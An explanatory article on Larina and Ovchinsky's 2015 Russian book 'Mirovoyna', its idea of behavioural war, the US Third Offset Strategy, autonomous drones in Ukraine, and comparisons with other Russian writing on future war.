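# Larina and Ovchinsky's "Mirovoyna: All Against All" and its account of future war

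## What is "Mirovoyna", and what kinds of war does it describe?

*Mirovoyna: All Against All* is a 2015 Russian book edited by Elena Larina, an analyst, and Vladimir Ovchinsky, a criminologist and police general. Its subject, according to its subtitle, is the latest concepts of "Anglo-Saxon" (American and British) military thought. The book appeared in Moscow while Russia and the West were in open conflict over Ukraine, and while Russian lawyers and political writers were arguing over what to call struggles with little or no shooting. "Mirovoyna" is one proposed name, a made-up word that combines "world", "peace" and "war".

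### The book and its editors

Larina and Ovchinsky cite the volume in their article *Новая военная стратегия США и поведенческие войны* ("The New US Military Strategy and Behavioral Wars", 2015), written for a Russian scholarly yearbook. They list it as *Мировойна: все против всех. Новейшие концепции англо-саксонской военной мысли*, Moscow, 2015, with themselves as editors. The entry gives no page count or publisher, so it doesn't confirm that Knizhny Mir published the book. It also doesn't confirm a variant subtitle, «Новейшие концепции боевых действий англосаксов» ("the latest Anglo-Saxon concepts of combat").

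Larina and Ovchinsky edited the book, and edited volumes usually contain other people's texts. In the article, they cite it twice as their source for the wording of the 2015 US National Security Strategy and once for the US Army's operating concept, "Win in a Complex World 2020–2040". The book probably prints such documents in Russian, in whole or in part, though the citations would fit equally well if it only quoted them at length.

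The argument set out below comes from the article. No chapter of the book stands behind it, and the book may differ.

Larina signed the article as general director of a Moscow company, Personalinvest. Ovchinsky signed as a doctor of law and adviser to Russia's interior minister. He had served in the Moscow region's police from 1976 to 1986, headed the Russian bureau of Interpol in the late 1990s and later advised the chairman of the Constitutional Court. The article argues somewhat as an investigator would, from motive and circumstantial evidence. Ovchinsky also belongs to the Izborsk Club, a circle of conservative and nationalist intellectuals that formed in 2012 around the novelist Alexander Prokhanov. Goetz (2015), in *Der Isborsker Klub*, labels the club's members Russia's anti-Western ideologues. The article fits that label well enough, since its opening paragraph equates American security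 strategy with global domination and a worldwide diktat.

### The title

"Mirovoyna" combines the Russian words *mir*, which means both "world" and "peace", and *voyna*, which means "war". It closely resembles *mirovaya voyna*, the ordinary Russian term for "world war", but a Russian reader can equally hear "peace-war" in it. Larina and Ovchinsky play on this ambiguity when they write that the United States is leading the world towards a permanent state of "mirovoyna" or, with the halves swapped, "voynomir". They mean a condition in which peace and war are no longer separate periods, so nobody could say when war broke out.

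"All against all" goes back to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who in the 1640s used the Latin phrase *bellum omnium contra omnes* ("war of all against all") to describe life without a common power. Hobbes also argued that war includes the whole period in which people are known to be ready to fight, as well as the battles themselves, which is close to a permanent "mirovoyna". The article does not mention Hobbes, however. A major difference is that Hobbes's people are rough equals who all have reason to fear each other, while in the article one power drives the conflict and everybody else is its instrument or its target.

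### Who fights, and by what means

Larina and Ovchinsky start from the American defeats in Iraq and Afghanistan, which they argue taught the United States to rebuild its armed forces and rethink how they fight. They say the resulting doctrine has five battlefields and seven spheres of confrontation. The battlefields are land, water, air, space and the electromagnetic environment, which they equate with cyberspace. The spheres are conventional armed combat, foreign-policy struggle, interference in another country's domestic politics, financial and economic conflict, information war, behavioural war, and technological rivalry.

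Only one of the seven kinds of war involves shooting. The United States plans to leave most of the conventional fighting to allies, sympathisers and forces it supports. It reserves a new generation of nuclear and other highly destructive weapons for itself as a last resort, and puts its main effort into unconventional means, which may do as much damage as ordinary arms or more. Larina and Ovchinsky see the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon effort announced in 2014 to keep American military superiority through new technology, as the programme that builds the tools.

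Larina and Ovchinsky need a broad definition of war to cover technological, informational and behavioural struggles and political subversion. They take one from a 2015 Russian report, *Помни войну* ("Remember War"), by V. Kovalev, S. Malkov and G. Malinetsky. The report defines war, or "hard confrontation", as a way of conducting a conflict without limits on the scale, instruments or methods of deliberate action against its participants. Larina and Ovchinsky consider this definition methodologically sound and say that all these activities fit it completely.

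The definition fits covert information campaigns less well than Larina and Ovchinsky allow. Such a campaign is normally limited on purpose, to avoid provoking an armed response, so the definition, read strictly, excludes it. It also excludes many undisputed wars, such as those in which a nuclear power fought for years without using its nuclear weapons. The definition includes no declaration, first shot or armistice to mark a war's beginning or end, and the article gives no other test for when a "mirovoyna" has started or what would end it.

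### Hybrid war, netwar and network-centric warfare

Other writers were describing similar kinds of conflict with terms of Western origin. Hybrid war combines regular force with irregular fighters, information, economic pressure and other non-military means. Netwar, which the American analysts John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt named in the 1990s, is conflict in which loosely linked groups fight as networks, without a central command. A scattered insurgent movement can wage it with mobile phones. Network-centric warfare, by contrast, is a way for a regular army to fight, with sensors, commanders and weapons sharing data over one network. It requires satellites, data links and a defence budget.

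Larina and Ovchinsky use none of these terms in the article, though their list of spheres overlaps heavily with what other Russians meant by hybrid war. Sazonova's *«Гибридная война»* ("Hybrid War", 2017), which examines the term from the standpoint of international law, describes it as an umbrella term for ways of acting on an opponent outside classic armed confrontation. Following another Russian author, V. S. Kotlyar, she distinguishes two uses. In the first, "hybrid war" means a mixture of irregular units, secret services, sabotage, financial and information operations, cyberattacks, and psychological influence on behaviour. In the second, it means a large subversive operation in which the attacking state sends no regular troops and relies on political forces inside the victim country, supplying them with money and publicity until the government falls or changes course. Nearly everything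 in both descriptions fits somewhere in the seven spheres. Larina and Ovchinsky's main change is to give behaviour its own sphere, separate from information.

Russian usage was loose in other ways too. Chimarov's (2016) *К вопросу о сетецентрическом формате гибридной войны XXI века* ("On the network-centric format of hybrid war in the 21st century") treats network-centric war as a component of hybrid war and dwells on its cognitive side. This brings an American idea about passing targeting data between units closer to the idea of influencing minds, which Larina and Ovchinsky assign to behavioural war.

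Many also suspected that the vocabulary was itself a Western weapon. Sazonova points out that few Russian or English speakers searched Google for "hybrid war" before the spring of 2014, and concludes that somebody deliberately planted the term in the media. The search record shows when interest rose but not that anyone planned it, and the annexation of Crimea that spring is enough to explain the rise.

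The two accounts differ most over what the law should do. Sazonova observes that states now avoid the word "war", which directly implies a breach of the UN Charter, and prefer "conflict" or "crisis". Larina and Ovchinsky accuse the Americans in particular of doing this, and want informational, technological and behavioural struggles, and subversion from within, to be called wars, although they grant that international lawyers would have to work this out. Sazonova is much less hopeful. International lawyers have used "state terrorism", a term with very similar content, for more than thirty years without a dedicated convention being adopted, and states that benefit from the absence of rules have little reason to write any. She also asks whether a cyberattack can justify self-defence. The question is harder still for behavioural war. If a foreign campaign to change a population's habits were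 legally a war, a government could claim the right to answer it with force, on evidence that almost nobody outside its own intelligence services could check.

### Behavioural war

Behavioural war takes up most of the article and is its most distinctive idea. Larina and Ovchinsky start from ordinary psychology. People save effort by doing a large part of what they do half-automatically, from habit and stereotype, even when they face difficult choices that seem to call for reflection. An attacker who knows a population's habits in enough detail can trigger a habit outside the situation that produced it, for his own purposes. This knowledge has only recently become available, because the internet is in effect a huge archive of behaviour and computers can now search it for patterns.

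Larina and Ovchinsky trace the term to Britain, where it had links with B. F. Skinner's behaviourist psychology. They connect the American version with "nudging", the proposal by economist Richard Thaler and lawyer Cass Sunstein that governments can steer people by changing how they present a choice, without forbidding any option. The standard example is a pension scheme that enrols employees unless they opt out.

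Larina and Ovchinsky insist that behavioural war is more than information war under another name. They argue that human activity goes beyond processing information, citing the Soviet thinker Evald Ilyenkov and a Soviet experiment in teaching deafblind children. Behaviour includes handling things, bodily reactions and other physical processes, so the weapons of behavioural war include physical and "orientational" techniques as well as messages. The distinction is reasonable as psychology but thin as an account of a weapon, since they describe none of these techniques and name no country, date or operation in which anyone used them. Nudging people with a pension form is also very different from controlling a foreign population. A nudge works because whoever designs the choice also controls the setting in which people make it, and a foreign power seldom has that control.

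### The Snowden affair as evidence

Larina and Ovchinsky examine the Edward Snowden affair more closely than any other episode, and they analyse no military campaign. Snowden, a former contractor, leaked documents in 2013 from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service. Larina and Ovchinsky accept that he wanted to expose illegal surveillance, but remark that specialists already knew the outline of most of what he revealed, and that it concerned wiretapping, financial monitoring, cyberweapons and the privacy of named individuals. His documents contain nothing about steering mass behaviour. From this they infer that the NSA's real work was such steering, and that the agency used the leak as cover for it once the leak had happened.

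Larina and Ovchinsky acknowledge that a reader may suspect a conspiracy theory. They reply with five converging facts, which concern supercomputers, new methods of data analysis, the NSA's data centre in Utah, American access to the world's data, and a series of conferences at which data scientists and advocates of nudging met intelligence officials.

Larina and Ovchinsky consider the Utah centre the most tangible proof. They put its capacity at one yottabyte and the world's yearly internet traffic at close to one zettabyte, and conclude that it could hold fifteen years of traffic, far more than espionage needs. But a yottabyte is a thousand zettabytes, so by their figures the centre could hold about a thousand years of traffic. They do not explain how they arrived at fifteen years or give a source for the capacity.

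*Mirovoyna* makes a better point about data. Snowden's revelations started a dispute over personal data, which identifies people by name. Statistical work on large populations doesn't need names, so protections for identifiable people may not affect it. The book adds that data brokers trade such records on a vast scale, and cites Marc Goodman's *Future Crimes* for the figure that one American firm, Acxiom, has 700 million people on file, with some 150 characteristics in most profiles. But it also claims, without citing a source, that any foreign internet company with shares on a New York exchange must give its anonymised data to the US government or lose its listing.

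All five facts, even if correct, would show means and interest, but not that a weapon is in use. Larina and Ovchinsky write that Western publications on behavioural war are almost impossible to find because the subject is secret, and that leading American media have been unofficially advised to discredit anyone who raises it. By this reasoning, both silence and criticism count as confirmation. The claim of secrecy is also hard to reconcile with their own list of seven spheres, which attributes the category of behavioural war to Pentagon documents and the speeches of the US defence secretary.

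### How the editors use foreign sources

Eight of the eleven items in the article's reference list are by foreign authors, two of them in Russian translation. Larina and Ovchinsky usually quote an American text and then read an intention into it. For example, they include a long extract from *Social Physics*, by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology data scientist Alex Pentland, that ends with the prospect of predicting and managing markets and revolutions. They treat Pentland's enthusiasm as a guide to what officials were planning at the conferences.

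Larina and Ovchinsky treat the National Security Strategy in the same way. They quote a passage listing American-led efforts to punish Russia and counter its aggression, destroy Islamic State, stamp out Ebola, stop the spread of nuclear materials and cut carbon emissions. They take it as the first official statement that Russia is the West's chief enemy. Russia comes first in the list, but the quoted words don't rank the items, and Islamic State is the only armed opponent that the United States undertakes to destroy in the passage.

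The article takes most of its quotations from Americans, but its thesis is Russian, so it does more than retell Western material. It is uncertain whether the book has the same balance, because a volume that mainly reprinted American doctrine could leave the editors room for little beyond a preface and notes.

Larina and Ovchinsky warn that unless Russia acts, states will stop being independent actors in world politics and will be guided, without perceiving it, in the service of a "supranational" financial and corporate elite. They present the American state as the aggressor in the opening pages, but by this stage they treat it as that elite's tool. Their brief advice is that Russia should respond very quickly with sophisticated, high-technology measures, backed by money and new legislation, but they do not name any of these measures.

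## What does the book say about robots, AI and American military plans?

Larina and Ovchinsky's 2015 article discusses American weapons that they want Russia to answer, but it does not mention robots, drones or autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action). The article is not evidence of what the book says about them. The claims about Acxiom's files and about foreign companies listed in New York also come from the article and should not be attributed to the book.

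*Mirovoyna* may still contain a US Army forecast about military robots. The article cites the Army's operating concept through the book, which would include the forecast if it prints the concept's appendix on science and technology in Russian. In that appendix, the Army expects autonomous and semi-autonomous machines to support soldiers at every level from squad to brigade.

### Artificial intelligence as a means of prediction

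In the article, AI is software for finding patterns in data about people. Larina and Ovchinsky write that the United States spent several hundred million dollars in four years on programs for analysing very large data sets. They cite grants from DARPA and IARPA, the research agencies of the American military and intelligence services. They say commercial firms rely mainly on mathematical statistics, while the agencies pay for systems built on category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), pattern recognition, neural computing and deep learning. A deep-learning program has many layers of adjustable numbers and learns from examples which features of the data matter. Larina and Ovchinsky say all these methods are orders of magnitude better than ordinary statistics at finding hidden connections and forecasting.

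Larina and Ovchinsky were right to single out deep learning, which is now the main method drones use to recognise vehicles. But they had the division between firms and agencies nearly backwards. By 2015 Google and Facebook were among the leading developers of deep learning and published much of their research, and category theory had almost no part in it. They also give no measurement to support "orders of magnitude". A program that recognises faces well may be useless for forecasting a revolution, because there are millions of faces to learn from but only a few revolutions.

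Their account of the hardware is even harder to check. They describe a network of American government supercomputers, set up in 1994 and later joined by British machines, which US Cyber Command has run since 2014. They put its power at half to two-thirds of the combined power of the world's 500 top-ranked supercomputers. They write that no data on the network exist anywhere and that the estimate comes from indirect calculations, which they do not show.

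### The weapon that Carter would not describe

Larina and Ovchinsky link this software to American military plans through a 2015 speech by Defence Secretary Ashton Carter. They write that Carter told the heads of technology companies and venture funds that his first priority was a unique weapon system that no other country could copy or use. It would draw on technologies and resources that only the United States possessed. When journalists later asked about the weapon, he refused to answer, saying that its nature ruled out wide discussion. Larina and Ovchinsky infer that he meant the behavioural weapon.

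Much of their case depends on this episode, yet they cite no source for the speech or the press conference. The nearest citation, to Goodman's *Future Crimes*, supports a different claim, that Chinese electronic intelligence had taken almost $300 billion worth of American military secrets in three years. Even if Carter said everything they attribute to him, his silence would be consistent with any secret weapon.

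One of Larina and Ovchinsky's own sources contains a more ordinary answer. They cite the speech of 15 November 2014 in which Carter's predecessor, Chuck Hagel, launched the programme. Hagel said he hoped for breakthroughs in robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and advanced manufacturing. Larina and Ovchinsky discuss big data at length but leave out robots.

### The Third Offset Strategy

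In American military usage, an "offset" is a technical advantage that makes up for an opponent's strength, usually in numbers. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet armies in Europe. The nuclear threat became less credible once the Soviet Union could retaliate with its own nuclear weapons, so in the 1970s the Pentagon turned to precision-guided weapons, sensors that could find armoured columns far behind the front, and stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. The United States used these technologies together effectively in the Gulf War of 1991.

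By 2014 China and Russia had their own guided missiles. Both countries could threaten the airfields, ports and ships that American forces would need in order to arrive, and disrupt the networks those forces relied on. The Pentagon wanted a new advantage that would restore conventional deterrence, the ability to discourage an attack without threatening nuclear war.

Hagel called the programme the Defense Innovation Initiative and expected it to develop into a third offset strategy. Larina and Ovchinsky combine the two names into the "Third Defence Innovation Initiative", so the article never uses the word "offset". Other Russian writers kept it. Bartenev, of Moscow State University, put the "third compensation strategy" in the title of an article on America's search for new technological foundations of military superiority. The omission matters because readers would understand from "offset"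 that the Pentagon was trying to make up for its rivals' gains. Without the word, the programme looks like only a bid for domination.

Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, gave the fullest public account on 14 December 2015, at a forum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He described five kinds of technology:

- learning machines that handle data too fast for people, for example to give warning of a missile or cyber attack
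- computers that help a person decide, such as the helmet display of the F-35 fighter, which combines the readings of many sensors into one picture
- equipment that assists a soldier's body and senses, such as wearable electronics
- crewed and uncrewed machines that fight as a team, such as a patrol aircraft working with surveillance drones
- networked, partly autonomous weapons that keep working when an enemy jams their communications or satellite navigation.

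In March 2016 Work said that the Pentagon would not give machines the authority to kill, and would make exceptions only for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He acknowledged that a rival might be more willing to give machines that authority, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete.

Much of this was still a hypothesis. According to a press report that mdoronin (2015) reposted in *Modern warfare*, Work expected the 2017 budget request to include $12–15 billion for wargames, experiments and demonstrations to test the military's theories about people and machines fighting together.

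Work justified the effort partly by pointing to Russia. Defense One's *The Pentagon is Nervous about Russian and Chinese Killer Robots* (2015) reports that he warned at the same forum that Russia was developing robots that could carry out military operations independently. Larina and Ovchinsky instead describe the United States as leading and Russia as needing to catch up. Both accounts are also arguments for spending money, which gives the officials and advisers who make them a reason to overstate the other side's progress.

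*Mirovoyna* probably went to press before Work's December speech. The article already lists the book, and it calls a Russian report that had been online since May 2015 "just published", so Larina and Ovchinsky were probably writing in the middle of that year. They could have used Hagel's speech and a January 2015 talk in which Work explained the two earlier offsets, but they could hardly have known his detailed scheme for joining people and machines.

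### The article beside the American documents

Larina and Ovchinsky's claim that American doctrine has five battlefields is close to the original. Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Army Operating Concept (AOC)* (2014), a notice of the document's release, describes an Army that projects power from land into the air, maritime, space and cyberspace domains, which makes five including land. But Larina and Ovchinsky define cyberspace loosely, equating it with the electromagnetic environment. Cyberspace consists of computer networks, many of which run through cables, while the electromagnetic environment includes radar beams and radio signals. They quote no American passage for the seven spheres of confrontation.

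Larina and Ovchinsky also treat a proposal as a settled plan when they write that the United States has adopted this doctrine. In the US Army, doctrine is guidance on how existing forces fight, whereas a concept is a proposal for how future forces might fight, which the Army then tests. The foreword to *Win in a Complex World*, published by the Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), presents the concept as a guide to developing the future force and a framework for learning.

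The concept also gives little support to their claim that the United States will leave most conventional fighting to others, since it describes how American soldiers will win wars with partners beside them. The Third Offset also counts against the claim, because conventional deterrence depends on an opponent believing that American forces would fight. Larina and Ovchinsky did have a real practice in mind. Against Islamic State in 2014 and 2015, the United States relied heavily on Iraqi and Kurdish ground troops and supported them from the air. But one campaign is weak evidence for a general plan.

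Larina and Ovchinsky infer hostile intent from documents that are more mixed than they allow. They correctly quote the 2015 National Security Strategy as saying that America must lead, but "worldwide diktat" is their own phrase, and they leave out the strategy's offer to remain open to cooperation with Russia if Russia changed course. In *2014 Green Book*, Perkins (2014), the general in charge of TRADOC, wrote that building the future Army meant more than "fixating on a single potential adversary". He added that war remains human in nature and comes from a clash of wills, and the U.S. Army's one-page summary of the concept also calls war a contest of wills. A general's published article is weak evidence of what his government privately wants, and the full concept does name Russia and China as competing powers. The concept suggests rivalry with several states, but it doesn't support the idea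 of a secret plan to steer whole populations.

The long quotation from Hagel needs the most caution. In the Russian version, he tasks his department with destroying threats pre-emptively and paralysing or destroying whoever poses them. This is hard to reconcile with a programme whose stated purpose was deterrence, and Larina and Ovchinsky do not give the English wording. The quotation is therefore best read as their rendering of the speech, not as Hagel's own words.

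### A Russian assessment from 2017

Vasily Kashin, of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and Michael Raska, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, gave a more concrete account of the Russian response in *Countering the U.S. Third Offset Strategy* (RSIS, 2017). They argue that the main technologies behind the American programme had worried Russia long before the programme had a name, and they describe two responses.

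One was to counter the third offset with the first, by prioritizing a wide range of strategic and tactical nuclear weapons. The reasoning is that better conventional weapons are less useful to an attacker if the defender can credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons. Kashin and Raska think a sophisticated nuclear arsenal can offset the conventional innovations of the United States, NATO and China.

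Russia's other response was to copy many of the American programmes on a smaller scale and with a narrower focus. In October 2012, two years before Hagel's speech, it had founded the Advanced Research Foundation, its counterpart to DARPA. The foundation's fields included AI, hypersonic vehicles, cognitive technologies and unmanned underwater vehicles. Kashin and Raska thought some Russian programmes were at an early stage, but saw more progress in directed-energy weapons, rail guns (which use electromagnetic force to fire projectiles), hypersonic vehicles and underwater drones. They thought the main difficulty was keeping funding steady.

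Larina and Ovchinsky also want a high-technology response, but nuclear deterrence would be of little use against the threat they describe. It requires a state to know that it has been attacked, and they say the victims of a behavioural weapon would not notice. Kashin and Raska's assessment is much easier to check against later events because it deals with weapons that a government can count, test and budget for.

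### Who chooses the target

The war in Ukraine has tested several expectations of 2015. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Killing machines* (2025), the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou predicted in *A Theory of the Drone* that automated weapons and the analysis of big data would revolutionise warfare. Other theorists expected swarms of machines that would communicate with each other and make some or all of their own decisions. Many assumed that a developed state would use such weapons against a less sophisticated opponent. Larina and Ovchinsky similarly assumed that only the United States would have the behavioural weapon. In Ukraine, however, both sides have built enormous numbers of attack drones, largely from cheap commercial parts.

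A pilot steers most of these drones by camera until they hit, so they are not autonomous weapons. An enemy can usually stop them by jamming the radio link, unless the drone trails a fibre-optic cable. With some drones, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and onboard software tracks it and steers the last stretch. Jamming at that point comes too late, but a person has still chosen the target.

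An autonomous weapon finds and chooses its own target, usually of a type and within an area that people have set beforehand. Such weapons are older than modern AI. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Harpy can find a radar by the signal it emits, but a drone that hunts for vehicles has to recognise them in a picture, where a civilian lorry may look much like a military one.

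Russia has probably begun to use drones of this kind. The evidence is in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2U drones found none of the components an operator would need to control them, but did find a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. On the battlefield, V2Us have flown through areas without usable communications, picked targets independently and coordinated in groups using visual markings. The missing radio equipment is good evidence that nobody steers the drone in flight, but weaker evidence that the drone chooses its target, because a drone without a radio could also fly to a place somebody selected before launch. The conclusion that it chooses its own target depends more on observed behaviour,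 largely as reported by Ukraine, so CSIS writes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. CSIS adds that Russia continues to develop and deploy it despite civilian casualties.

The V2U did not require the most advanced AI. Russian developers put narrow recognition programs on small onboard computers. For other military and government software, they adapt freely available American, European and Chinese language models. CSIS concludes that Russia has achieved autonomy in individual machines at the front but is far from automating the whole process from finding a target to ordering the strike.

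Larina and Ovchinsky write that nobody outside America would be able to copy the weapon they describe. In the study, American companies accounted for about 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory hardware among 705 AI-related components from Russian unmanned systems. China supplied less than 9 per cent of all the components. Larina and Ovchinsky were right that American computing would matter a great deal in new weapons. They expected it to give the United States a monopoly, but most of these parts are ordinary commercial electronics, and Russia obtained them despite sanctions.

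Russian specialists disagree about how much AI has changed so far. In *The Digital War Is the New Reality* (2026), Baluyevsky, a former chief of the Russian general staff, and Pukhov, the head of a Moscow defence think tank, credit the "drone revolution" to small, cheap hardware and better networks. They expect AI to remain secondary for a long time. The Centre for Strategic Research North-West, a St Petersburg think tank, expects autonomy to play a larger role in future. Its slide presentation of March 2026 forecasts exponential growth in the reach of operations once armies overcome the limit on how many machines one operator can control. That limit still applies to most drones, which gives some support to Baluyevsky and Pukhov's view of the present.

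The closest American successor to Work's crewed and uncrewed teams is the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a pilotless jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Two competing prototypes first flew in 2025.

The American rule on such weapons, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, three years before *Mirovoyna*, and was revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, and what counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions such as supervised defences against incoming missiles. The directive could therefore allow an American drone that chose its own targets, as the V2U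 appears to do, if it passed its tests and the officials agreed.

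## How was the book received, and how does it compare with other Russian writing on future war?

Searches of the Russian web found no reviews of *Mirovoyna* and no citations of it except by its own editors. This is weak evidence of how Russians received the book, because a general web search can easily miss reviews in newspapers, in military journals and on the Izborsk Club's site, where they would most likely appear.

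Foreign surveys of Russian military writing are not much help either. *Visions of Future Warfare in Russian Military Publications* (Wawrzeniuk and Göransson, 2021) examines three Russian journals from 2014 to 2019 and mentions neither Larina nor Ovchinsky in its discussion. But it covers publications with many expert authors and mostly leaves out newspapers and popular journals, so a book on American doctrine edited by an analyst and a police general could have sold well and still fallen outside the survey.

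### Behavioural war in the military journals

The idea of behavioural war did reach Russian military writers. Thomas (2019), in *Russian Military Thought*, a study for the US European Command, describes a 2017 debate in Russian military journals. One contributor, Valeriy Kiselev, wrote of "behavior wars" that manipulate the habits and stereotypes people acquire from their social groups, life histories and culture. Larina and Ovchinsky had made much the same argument two years earlier. Kiselev may have taken the idea from them or from a source they shared. If he took it from them, he could have found it in their article rather than in *Mirovoyna*.

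Two scholars from Nizhny Novgorod, Anatoliy Rudakov and Sergey Ustinkin, proposed a similar idea in 2018, which they called "neuro-marketing". As Wawrzeniuk and Göransson summarise it, an attacker uses data about people to change their sense of identity, until students, experts and politicians promote a foreign state's interests without being ordered or rewarded, and without realising it. Rudakov and Ustinkin expected the United States to lead because Google, Facebook and Twitter must hand over such data on request. They did not mention China, which collects it on 1.4 billion citizens. Larina and Ovchinsky's argument was therefore less eccentric in Russia than it may look from outside, though the fact that others made a similar argument is not evidence that it is true.

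### Popov and Khamzatov's "War of the Future"

Igor Popov and Musa Khamzatov, two retired colonels, published *War of the Future* in 2016, and its reception is much easier to trace. In *The War of the Future*, a review for the NATO Defense College, Persson (2017) called it an important book. Wawrzeniuk and Göransson write that it holds an important position in Russian military discussions, but make no claim about its influence on policy. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian Military Theorists Consider Future War* went further, treating it as a guide to what Russia's top commanders wanted. That is harder to accept, because Popov and Khamzatov complain that the Russian military will not listen to thinkers outside the system.

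Popov worked for 28 years in psychological operations and research. Khamzatov was a fighter pilot and later held staff and command posts, including in the General Staff. The editors of *Mirovoyna* came from business and the police.

The sources differ as well. Popov and Khamzatov fill more than 800 pages with essays and excerpts, drawing on Carl von Clausewitz, Sun Tzu, the Soviet strategist Aleksandr Svechin and current American doctrine. They also include the proceedings of round tables on Syria and hybrid war, which they organised at a Moscow military newspaper in 2013 and 2015. Baluyevsky, the former chief of the general staff, took part in the one on Syria.

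Larina and Ovchinsky rely mostly on American texts, which they search for signs of hostile intent. Other civilian commentators work in a similar way. Leonid Savin edits the website Geopolitika.ru, and the publisher of his book *New Ways of Waging War* advertises that its main data come from American official bodies, research centres and specialist publications. Popov and Khamzatov also read American material, but partly with envy. They admire the United States for letting sergeants, biologists and journalists join the discussion of future war, and think this openness has put American military thought far ahead of Russia's.

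### System-network war

"System-network war" is Popov and Khamzatov's version of network-centric warfare. They want the network to join whole systems, so that reconnaissance, command, navigation, supply and repair work together with the fighting units. The phrase is older than their book; General Makhmut Gareev attacked it in 2005 as one of several fashionable labels.

Popov and Khamzatov call the next step "knowledge-centric war". Individual soldiers would receive the picture of the battle that only commanders used to have, and could then act with less direction from above. Forces could spread over a large area to avoid being hit, gather quickly to strike, and spread out again. Popov and Khamzatov borrow this tactic, "swarming", from Arquilla and Ronfeldt, the Americans who named netwar.

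The concept also covers the defence of Russia's territory. Popov and Khamzatov argue that no country has a safe rear area any more, because an enemy can act directly against its economy, population and infrastructure. In their view, the National Guard and similar forces could not resist this alone, so every government institution has to take part. They want flexible units that combine soldiers with cyber and psychological specialists, and even historians, economists and anthropologists.

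Popov and Khamzatov say Russia can withstand three kinds of opponent: the high-technology forces of advanced economies, armies organised on twentieth-century principles, and irregular groups. Eurasia Daily Monitor points out that they hardly consider what happens when two networked armies fight each other, which is a serious gap. Each side would try to blind the other's sensors and cut its links, and both could lose the advantages that Popov and Khamzatov expect from sharing data.

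Larina and Ovchinsky describe behavioural war as requiring no army. System-network war is a programme that Russia could try to carry out, and a general could test parts of it in an exercise.

### Whether non-military means count as war

Both pairs of authors say that a state can wage war without armed force, but they start from different definitions of war. Larina and Ovchinsky adopt a definition of war as conflict without limits on its methods. Popov and Khamzatov start from Clausewitz, who called war an act of violence to compel an opponent to do one's will. They argue that he did not restrict this to military violence, and that the idea must now include economic, political, religious, ideological, psychological and cultural violence.

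Their definition gives war a purpose, compelling an opponent, which helps to separate it from ordinary trade or persuasion. But Clausewitz is a poor authority for it, because he says in the first chapter of *On War* that he means physical force. Without that limit, economic sanctions, or even a television series made to change foreign opinion, would seem to count as acts of war.

Popov and Khamzatov write that demonstrations against a government, sometimes followed by foreign intervention, can throw a country into "controlled chaos", and they consider this a new type of warfare. Many Russian officials and officers use "controlled chaos" to mean disorder that they believe the United States creates on purpose. Popov and Khamzatov add that the Soviet Union collapsed despite its nuclear weapons and powerful army. The collapse shows that armed strength can't save every state, but it isn't evidence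 that a foreign power brought the Soviet Union down.

This way of thinking has an older Russian source in Evgeny Messner, a tsarist officer who went into exile after the civil war. During the Cold War, he argued that nuclear weapons would push conflict into rebellion, terrorism and psychological struggle. He called this *myatezhevoyna*, "rebellion-war", and said it was the name of the Third World War. Popov and Khamzatov quote him often. The word "Mirovoyna" is built in the same way and has a similar meaning, but nothing shows that Larina and Ovchinsky had Messner in mind.

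The Russian military never settled what counts as war. Its official doctrine defines war as the use of military force to resolve conflicts between or within states. According to Thomas, the General Staff Academy held a conference on the term in 2016, and the debate continued in journals the next year. Some contributors insisted that military means remained important, especially when a major power confronts a weaker one. Others thought non-military means might capture territory or change a government. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, planned a forum for August 2017 to discuss the results, but no report of it has appeared.

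Two of the answers resemble that of *Mirovoyna*. Sergey Chekinov and Sergey Bogdanov, both retired officers, wrote of a permanent war of a new type in which the distinction between military and peaceful means disappears. Gareev, by then writing with Nikolay Turko, argued that Russia could declare a state of war on the basis of threats to its economy, ideology or information sphere. This would give the broad definition legal consequences, because a government could put the country on a war footing over what it judged to be an ideological threat, even without an armed attack.

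Gerasimov was more conservative than Larina and Ovchinsky, who expect the main effort in future war to come from outside the armed forces. In 2019 he said that waging war combines military and non-military measures, with the armed forces in the deciding role.

### The weight given to technology

Larina and Ovchinsky expect computers and behavioural data to give one country decisive power, while Popov and Khamzatov expect many kinds of equipment to matter. Popov and Khamzatov think artificial intelligence will first produce autonomous and semi-autonomous machines for supply, maintenance and similar work, along with smarter missiles. They are pessimistic about combat robots because of their likely price and doubtful results, and expect human soldiers to remain superior for the foreseeable future, except in contaminated areas.

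This has held up only in part. Soldiers still have to take and hold ground in Ukraine, but useful armed machines turned out to be much cheaper than Popov and Khamzatov feared. They also proposed replacing infantry fighting vehicles in cities with automated helicopters carrying two crew members, two gunners and six soldiers, but small, cheap drones have been far more important than such helicopters.

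Popov and Khamzatov write that "social technologies", meaning ways of influencing a society from within, may neutralise even the most sophisticated weapons. They agree with Larina and Ovchinsky on this, but still want Russia to keep nuclear weapons and forces for every kind of conflict. Persson places Popov and Khamzatov between a Russian school that stresses modern equipment and another that stresses the qualities of the soldier and the lessons of military history.

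### Political commentary and military science

Russian officers regard the study of war as a science with its own institutions. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Military Thought on the Changing Character of War* describes this science as a system of knowledge that includes strategy, the nature of war and ways to prevent it. Its forecasts are supposed to help the state decide which forces and weapons it needs. In *Russian Forecasts of Future War* (Thomas, 2019), a retired general, V. V. Kruglov, recommends a new forecast every three to six months. Gerasimov speaks to the Academy of Military Sciences each year and asks its members to work on particular problems.

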